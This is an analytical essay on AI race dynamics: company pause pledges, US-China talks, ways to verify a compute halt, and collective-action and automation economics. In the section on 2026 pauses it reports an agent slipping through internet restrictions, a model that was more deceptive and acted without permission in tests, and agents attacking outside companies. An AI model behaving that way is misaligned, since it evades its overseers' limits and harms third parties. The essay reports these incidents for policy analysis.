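The companies' main argument for continuing is that if they stopped, someone worse would lead. OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a version of this argument in 2023. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that building superintelligence gets cheaper every year and more groups are trying, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from the same year, argued that stopping forever would also be undesirable because the benefits are so great.

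Amodei argues that his company, Anthropic, lowers the total risk by starting what he calls a "race to the top", in which safe practices spread because they help a company compete. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". There is some public evidence of imitation, since OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

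Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is a bad trade if the best practices remain inadequate. In terms of the two-firm example, the dispute is about whether adding a careful firm raises the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to 15 or lowers it to 8. Examples of copied safety practices cannot settle this, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

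Anthropic's promises now depend more on what its rivals do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new rule resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a small lead leaves little room for safety. A defender of such policies could reply that voluntary rules are useful even if companies can change them, because legislators find it easier to require what developers already do.

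In June, Anthropic called on frontier developers to build a verifiable way to slow down or temporarily stop together in case AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic said one company could not manage the problem alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the technology blog Tech Trenches, treated this as an offer to slow down only if every rival did the same and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

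That criticism is fair if a company would want to continue even after all its rivals had stopped, but too harsh if the companies are in the middle range of the two-firm example, where they lack a believable conditional promise. Amodei has not made clear which case applies to him. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Of these reasons, only the concern about authoritarian states would disappear if everyone stopped. thezvi has asked him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties.

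### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it meant to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

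In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, in tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancelled release is weak evidence of sacrifice, because Altman described it as a normal decision not to ship a model that would have served users badly. The pause in training was a larger sacrifice, and OpenAI later wrote of a "real competitive cost".

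Amodei published his first essay on pacing the same month. He had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He wrote that he had changed his mind by 2026 because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

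He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman agreed about pacing but said companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", he wrote, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

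AI companies kept releasing new models. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, thezvi had suggested that Anthropic hold back new top models until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Such a promise needs a shared measure of catching up, which the companies didn't have.

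On 30 November both companies published further plans. Amodei said that Anthropic's six-week delay had moved its next main training run from November to January, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security and safety work by then. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and allow a qualified agency to extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed Anthropic's shorter wait to the pressure on companies to satisfy investors and keep up.

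OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A firm in the middle range of the two-firm example would have the same complaint.

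OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and other tests. It has promised to publish its own figures. That may be risky, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities often makes the race more dangerous. But they also note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs, and companies can already see roughly how capable their rivals' released models are. Information about precautions, which outside evaluators could supply, would be more useful to a firm deciding whether its rival has slowed down.

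### Whether these steps are enough

Critics object first that Anthropic would slow down too little. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop the car. Häggström assumes that once AI can improve itself, six more generations of models would put it beyond Anthropic's control. Waiting 14 days per generation would then gain 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

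On the same assumptions, the wait that Amodei wants from Congress would gain 12 to 18 months. That is roughly the year or two he said would make a great difference, while 84 days is far short of it. By his own estimate, then, most of the benefit depends on a law that does not exist. Amodei answers that even a short wait prevents a new model from going straight to work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. He also calls the six-week delay "very substantial" when companies are only a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

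Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do, on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". It makes sense for someone whose D is above 670. The public alarm caused by a leading company shutting down might also change what rivals and governments do, an effect the two-firm example leaves out. The companies again reply that someone worse would lead. Either side could be right, since no leading AI company has tried stopping unilaterally.

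Outsiders also have trouble checking what the companies have done. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic reported a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check, because research on making a model reliable can also make it more capable, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

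The companies' best answer is outside evaluators. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. But thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's plan has a larger gap. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

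A third complaint is the common one that regulation favours large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that large companies would end up writing the rules under Amodei's plan. He adds that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could block a model. Amodei's general answer to the complaint is to exempt smaller companies. Lawfare, a legal publication, points to the example of California's and New York's frontier AI laws, parts of which apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups reply that the rules still burden them.

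The objection is weak against the waiting period, because a wait that begins when a company trains a significantly more capable model would hold back the leader and give followers time to catch up. It is stronger against the required risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, which a newcomer would have to start paying for just as it became able to compete with the leaders.

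## Rivalry between states and the difficulty of checking a halt

A government could solve much of the companies' problem with a law that binds every developer in its country, so that no firm falls behind a domestic rival by slowing down. It may still refuse to pass one, because the law would not bind developers abroad. If the country stops and a rival state carries on, the rival may end up with stronger weapons, better tools for cyberattacks or a richer economy.

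### Why states are harder to stop than firms

If competition law allows it, two firms that agree to pause can ask a court to enforce the agreement. The United States and China have no such authority above them. If one broke an agreement to pause, the other could respond only with its own measures, such as tariffs, sanctions or resuming its own development.

States can also keep secrets legally. A company that lies to investors about delaying a training run risks prosecution, but a government can classify the run and prosecute the person who reveals it. A company that loses the race can also merge with the winner or sell something else, while a government that falls far behind a hostile rival may fear for the country's security.

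These differences make it harder to deter cheating. Suppose a state that secretly breaks an agreement gains G if it is not caught and loses L if it is, and that the chance of detection is p. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so deterrence requires p to be above G/(G + L). If G and L are equal, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching the state. If G is nine times L, they need a chance above 90 percent. But G depends on what the state believes about AI. A government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence would see little to gain from secretly building one, so weaker inspections would deter it.

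### The American and Chinese positions

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the national-security case against a halt in November 2026. He called American AI laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI and said "there's no turning back on this", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He was talking mainly about cyberattacks, many of which he blamed on Chinese models. A defender with a weaker model than the attacker may not find and fix a flaw before the attacker uses it.

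That is a good reason not to stop alone, but a weaker objection to a joint halt, under which the attackers' models would stop improving too. A lead also doesn't protect a country from its own models. The agents that hacked into an Australian government data portal this year belonged to OpenAI, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* noted.

President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration calls AI in general "SI", for "super intelligence". After meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions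 of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. A halt to frontier development would almost certainly not meet that condition.

Chinese leaders talk more about control and less about winning. In Shenzhen, Xi called on China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and says it will also keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

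China regulates publicly available AI more strictly than American federal law does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion. But these rules exempt research that has not reached the public and set no limit on the size of a training run. They show that the Chinese government can control its AI companies, but it has not used that power to halt frontier development.

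### What the two governments have agreed

The first official AI dialogue under the US-China trade talks took place in New York in September. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The governments then announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "SI" and the Chinese text uses "AI". Both schedule the next exchange for no later than November.

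It is unclear from public reports whether that exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent was preparing for it and expected the two sides to share methods of testing models and set up a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as planned for that month. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but their conversation was not the planned working session of officials.

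The Shenzhen meeting produced one understanding on AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has defined a major military action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

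The incident channel could still be valuable. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government would need some way to find out that this was not an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other of that today. But such a channel helps rivals avoid a war over an accident without requiring either of them to slow development.

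Holding the dialogue within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He already meet regularly and have the authority to make deals. But AI safety can then become one more item to trade against tariffs and soybeans, and the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The American lead and the sale of chips

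How much the United States would risk by slowing down depends on how far ahead it is. Trump says it leads "by a lot". Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The gap between models is much smaller. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. China can lag less in models than in chips because its developers can import or rent foreign chips, use more of the weaker domestic ones, and learn from American research.

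With a seven-month lead, the United States could wait 90 days once, as Amodei wants Congress to require after major training runs, and still be ahead. Three such waits would use up the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down, since some of their progress comes from studying American models, but nobody knows how much.

Advanced chips are the resource that the US government can most easily withhold, but its decisions to allow their sale to China fit poorly with the idea of a race and suggest that it does not value its lead only as protection. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful but not leading AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.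 Tencent could buy 150,000 of these chips and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies.

More charitable explanations are that sales bring in revenue and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Also, none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed products, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China as it tries to build its own chips.

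Other US decisions do look like moves in a race. On 16 November the Commerce Department limited Chinese developers' ability to rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Some members of Congress want a permanent ban on both selling the most advanced chips to China and giving it remote access to them. China's foreign ministry called the American controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

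Together, these decisions suggest that the US government weighs security against profit and diplomacy case by case. This weakens the claim that security concerns leave it no choice about AI. If the government can accept some loss of advantage to protect Nvidia's sales, it could in principle do the same for safety.

### How inspectors could check a halt

A promise to halt must set a limit that inspectors can measure. Most proposals start with computing power, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24,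 and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The table shows roughly what a cheat would have to hide to finish a training run within a year. It assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Size of training run (operations) | H100 chips needed for one year | Power needed |
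|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 110 megawatts |

Satellites can photograph the large power lines and cooling equipment that a 110-megawatt site needs, but a 1-megawatt site could fit inside an ordinary factory. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a state could repeat a run of that size with about 1,600 hidden chips.

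**Counting the chips.** Inspectors have to know where the chips are, and the best place to start is the factory, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and their records show how many they have sold. Chips already in use are harder to find. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that bought heavily from Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. US Commerce agents investigated it for months before the department put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Under a treaty, China would declare its chips and let inspectors check them against sales records, which is easier than tracing chips without the buyers' cooperation. But a hidden cluster of 800 chips would be less than 0.1% of the number the Commerce Department approved for Chinese buyers.

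Export controls may provide some of the tools needed to check a halt. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and Congress is considering a system to track licensed chips, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*. But the controls also make checking harder by encouraging China to build its own chips, for which no foreign company holds the sales records.

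A registered data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. An agreement to switch off large data centres would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could measure their power use. A ban on training that lets companies keep serving customers would cost the economy much less, but inspectors would have to check what the chips are computing without learning commercial or military secrets.

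*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check compliance with an agreement using six largely independent methods, several of which still need substantial research and development. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Even if each method had only a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it less than 5 percent of the time, provided they were independent. But a determined government could weaken several at once, for instance by moving the work to a secret site staffed by loyal employees.

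Two countries that agree to a halt could inspect each other or create an international agency to do it. In either case, foreigners or their devices would enter buildings that may also be used for military work. The host would worry about spying, and the inspecting side would worry that the host had tampered with the equipment. Large-scale AI training is harder to detect than nuclear tests, which distant instruments can pick up, but easier to detect than biological weapons research in an ordinary laboratory.

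### Why a limit on computing power wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. Training a model that now takes 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts for a year would then take 800 chips and 1 megawatt. Satellites might find the larger site, but the smaller one could be hidden in a factory. The estimated range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold drop could take from under a year and a half to nearly four years.

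A halt would probably slow this progress, because researchers need large computers to test many of their ideas, but it would not stop it. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training that takes much less computing power than the original run, or by letting it work longer on each problem.

Partly for this reason, the draft treaty sets a low limit, which leaves a margin between what a cheat could do in secret and what might be dangerous. The limit may have to fall further as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would be much harder to check than the number of chips, because a small team can come up with a dangerous idea without a data centre. It would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, which many people who accept limits on giant computers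 would oppose. OpenAI's leaders raised a similar concern in 2023, when they warned that stopping superintelligence might take a global surveillance regime.

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into force today, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Baker and colleagues study finer rules that would let AI development continue under supervision, but these rules depend on equipment that is not ready. So a blunt halt is closer to being verifiable than a well-targeted one, but governments are least willing to accept a blunt halt.

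### Whether the other side would stop

Many opponents of a halt say that China would never agree to one, and its agreement would probably be hard to get. China is investing heavily in its own chips, and a country that is behind may see a halt as a way to keep it there. China would also have to admit inspectors from a rival that is restricting its access to technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

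But neither government appears to have asked the other for a halt, so a refusal has not been established. The published aims of their talks cover testing, incidents and the military use of AI, and do not mention a joint halt. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested topics for November that included how to define a serious loss of control and what should happen to a party that fails to report one. Such rules would fall far short of a halt, but a government interested only in winning would have little reason to want them discussed.

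In March 2024, leading Chinese scientists joined Bengio, Hinton and others at a meeting in Beijing and called for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. The Chinese scientists included Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Scientists do not set policy in either China or the United States, but the statement shows that some in China, as in the West, fear losing control of AI.

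A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, with stronger quotations to support it. Trump has promised not to let anyone stifle AI, and his Treasury Secretary has said that there is no turning back. If each government treats the other's refusal as certain, neither has a reason to make an offer.

The United States could offer a pause that would begin only once both sides could verify it, without giving up its lead while it waited for an answer. The more serious risk is that China accepts and then cheats. American companies have employees who talk to journalists and shareholders who sue, so a secret American programme would probably come to light sooner than a Chinese one. That is a strong reason not to rely on a signed agreement alone, and a reason to develop the monitoring equipment now, which the two governments could do before either had agreed to stop anything.

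## Concentrated gains and scattered losses

Rivalry with China may explain why the United States won't halt AI alone, but it explains less well why Congress has not passed milder measures, such as the bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models. Another explanation is that a few parties each gain a great deal from AI, while the losses fall on many people who each have little reason or power to act.

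### Why large groups struggle to act

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it, even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it. Social scientists had previously taken for granted that they would. Clean air, higher farm prices and safer technology are collective goods, which means that if one member of the group gets them, so do all the others. Members who do nothing still benefit, so each can free ride on the efforts of the rest.

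Suppose a collective good is worth V to a group and costs C, and one member receives a fraction F of the benefit. That member will pay for it alone only if F × V is larger than C. In a small group, somebody often has a large enough share. A few members may also provide the good together when none would pay alone, because each notices if another stops contributing. In a very large group, each member's F is tiny and nobody notices a missing contribution. Large groups must also spend more on finding members and reaching agreement before they can achieve anything.

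Suppose a looser rule would bring one firm $1 billion and cost 200 million people $10 each. The public would lose $2 billion, twice what the firm gained. Lobbying that raises the chance of the looser rule by ten percentage points is worth $100 million to the firm. A letter from a member of the public that lowers the chance by one in a million is worth a thousandth of a cent to its writer, far less than the value of the time it takes to write. The same letter is worth $2,000 to the public as a whole, but almost all of that goes to other people.

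The public could match a $100 million lobbying budget if everyone gave 50 cents, but each person would be just as well protected if only the others paid. Firms that share the gain are also tempted to let others pay, but less so. If ten firms split the $1 billion gain and the lobbying bill equally, each would still gain $100 million for its $10 million, and ten firms can easily see who hasn't paid.

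Olson pointed out that 825 of the 1,247 organisations in an index of US lobbying filings from the late 1940s represented business. Most industries have few enough firms to organise, while the far more numerous consumers and taxpayers had little organised representation.

Large groups can overcome free riding with selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. American unions grew large partly by making membership compulsory in many workplaces. The American Medical Association offered doctors a medical journal and help with malpractice suits, and could then lobby with the money and influence its members brought. Social pressure can work too, but mainly among people who know each other, so a large group does better as a federation of small ones. A campaign to slow down AI has few selective incentives to offer, and if it succeeds, people who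 never joined will be just as safe as its members.

### Why extinction risk is a scattered loss

Extinction is a diffuse loss, even though each person would lose everything, because the benefit of preventing it is shared. Someone who values their own life at $10 million gains only one cent from an act that cuts the risk of extinction by a billionth. The same person should pay up to $10,000 for a safer car that removes a one in a thousand chance of dying in a crash. The car's owner gets most of the safety that the money buys, while a lower risk of extinction protects everyone, whether or not they helped.

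If all 8 billion people valued their lives equally, an act worth one cent to the person doing it would be worth $80 million to humanity.

Olson thought that even an unselfish person would not contribute to a large group's goal, because one person's effect is imperceptible. He compared such a person to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. This argument doesn't work when one person has a small chance of preventing an enormous loss. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth saves eight lives on average, which is an excellent reason for an altruist to act. But nobody can tell whether a given letter or donation cuts the risk by a billionth, by much less or not at all.

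He also allowed an exception for people who think the stakes are infinite. Someone who expects infinite benefits from a utopia could rationally work for it as one of millions, because even a tiny share of an infinite benefit outweighs the effort. The same reasoning applies to anyone who considers extinction infinitely bad, and it may help explain why some people devote their careers to preventing it. Most people do not value even their own lives that highly, since they accept small risks of death to save time or money.

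### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed that small groups with a lot at stake almost always win, which Olson's logic alone would imply. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* explains that he classified policies by whether people see the costs and benefits as concentrated on a few or spread over many. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

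| | Many share the costs | A few bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| Many share the benefits | Majoritarian politics (public pensions) | Entrepreneurial politics (pollution limits) |
| A few get the benefits | Client politics (a subsidy for one industry) | Interest-group politics (a dispute between unions and employers) |

A binding pause on frontier AI is mostly a case of entrepreneurial politics, because a few companies and their investors would bear large and obvious costs while everyone would become slightly safer. Such a policy needs a political entrepreneur, perhaps a senator or a campaigner, to rouse people who were not paying attention. According to Contemporary Thinkers, this kind of politics was unexpectedly powerful in the United States between 1966 and 1994. Early in that period, Congress passed major laws on car safety and air pollution despite resistance from large industries.

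A transparency law also spreads its benefits across the public and concentrates its costs on a few companies. But writing reports costs an AI company far less than stopping its main training runs, so the company has less reason to fight a transparency law than a pause. This fits the record so far, since three states have enacted transparency laws and no government has ordered a pause.

A permit for a data centre usually leads to interest-group politics. The operator and the landowner gain, while the neighbours face noise and competition for water and power, so both sides have strong reasons to attend the council meeting. If the main cost is instead a slightly higher electricity bill for millions of customers, the result is client politics, and most of the people who pay may never hear of the permit.

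These classifications depend on what people believe, and both sides can try to change those beliefs. AI companies can describe a pause as a loss for every user and every patient waiting for a cure, which would make the pause a case of majoritarian politics. A pause that applied only to the leading companies would give their smaller rivals a reason to support it. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* cautions that Wilson's typology is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes.

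Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson classified changes in policy, so starting a pause and ending one can involve different kinds of politics. Lifting a pause would bring large gains to a few companies and spread the added risk over everyone, which makes it client politics. If lawmakers had to renew the pause every year, the companies would have a new chance to end it each time, after public attention had moved elsewhere.

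### The layoff trap

Job losses can hurt even the firms that cause them, because workers who lose their income buy less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) asks whether firms that foresee this would hold back on automation. In its model, N identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses the fraction α of its tasks to hand over to AI.

Automating a task saves a firm the wage w minus the cost of the AI. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and they would have spent a fraction λ of the unrecovered wages on the firms' product. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The N firms share the market equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N.

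- Each firm choosing for itself: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k
- All firms choosing together: α = (s − ℓ)/k

One of their illustrations, put in dollars, has seven firms, a wage of $100 per task, an AI cost of $30 per task and k = 100. Workers recover 30 percent of lost wages and spend half of their income on the product. Automating a task saves a firm $70 and reduces sales across all seven firms by $35, but the firm itself loses only $5 of those sales. Each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, which adds about $1.60 to its profit per original task and cuts workers' total income by 45.5 percent. If all the firms stopped at 35 percent, automation would add about $6.10 to profit per original task, and workers' income would fall by 24.5 percent.

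Firms that foresee the loss of sales still automate, because automating 65 percent of tasks is the most profitable choice for each firm whatever its rivals do. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent, since it would bear the entire loss, and with very many firms the rate approaches 70 percent. If automation instead saved only $20 per task and all tasks were equally easy to automate, the seven firms would face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between AI developers. Each would gain $15 per task from its own automation but end up $15 per task worse off once all seven had automated.

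In the model, more productive AI makes the problem worse. Each firm tries to use it to take customers from its rivals, so their efforts cancel out.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six kinds of remedy. The table applies their formulas to the seven firms, which automate 30 percentage points too much if nobody intervenes.

| Remedy | Excess automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 30 points | People receive it whether or not they lose their jobs, so it doesn't change what a layoff costs the firm |
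| Tax on profits | 30 points | It takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation |
| Giving workers all the profits | 26 points | Workers spend only part of the money on the firms' product |
| Retraining that raises recovered wages from 30 to 65 percent | 15 points | It halves the loss of sales |
| Agreement among six of the seven firms | 5 points for members, 30 for the seventh firm | Members ignore only the sales that the seventh firm loses |
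| Tax of $30 per automated task | None | It charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose |

An agreement among firms to limit automation would probably not last, because each firm could earn more by breaking it and can't easily see how much its rivals automate. A tax on automation would not require firms to trust each other, and the revenue could pay for retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. But the government would have to measure automation in each firm, and firms might move the work abroad to avoid the tax.

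The result depends heavily on displaced workers losing income. If they found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. In the basic model, owners also spend none of their profits on the product. If they spent half, the excess would shrink from 30 to about 26 points. Falling wages would make automation less attractive, but would remove the excess only if they fell so far that automation was no longer profitable.

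A more serious limitation is that the model measures gains and losses in money rather than goods. The firms produce the same amount however much they automate, and the price falls until they have sold all of it, so customers with other sources of income get more for their money. The comparison of profits and wages leaves this gain out.

Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, makes a related objection to a popular Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs cause spending to collapse. He says the scenario stops after the first step and leaves out what happens to prices, and to demand when intelligence becomes much cheaper. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do include falling prices, but in their model cheaper products never lead people to spend more of their income on them.

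The model gives good reason to think that knowing about a harm doesn't stop competing firms from causing it, but it cannot show that the harm will be large. If it were large, profits would fall during mass layoffs, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not reached the scale needed for that. Even if profits did fall, firms might not ask for the tax that would help them. They would all earn more if the government returned the revenue to them, but each could leave the lobbying to others.

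### Who gains from AI and who loses

The largest financial gains from AI go to relatively few owners. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI reorganised the same month, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, a stake then worth around $135 billion. A law that cut the stake's value by a tenth would have cost Microsoft about $13.5 billion, so the company had good reason to take an interest in AI policy.

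Millions of people own small parts of these companies through pensions and index funds. In late 2025, Nvidia made up about 8 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so a worker with $50,000 in a fund tracking the index had about $4,000 in Nvidia. The richest tenth of American households held nearly 90 percent of all household-owned shares, but a halt that caused AI shares to crash would also hurt many people who have never thought of themselves as AI investors.

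Users gain too, and there are over a billion of them. Meta said in May 2025 that a billion people a month used its AI assistant, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT that October. Many of them pay nothing for help with writing, programming or medical questions. If training more capable models were banned, they would lose only later improvements. If a billion users each valued a year of improvements at $20, a year's delay would cost them $20 billion in total, but hardly any of them would protest over a $20 loss.

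A halt would also cause losses scattered among AI users. But users have wealthy allies, since the companies that want to keep developing AI can speak for them while serving their own interests. People who want a slower pace have few such allies, because few businesses earn more when AI improves slowly.

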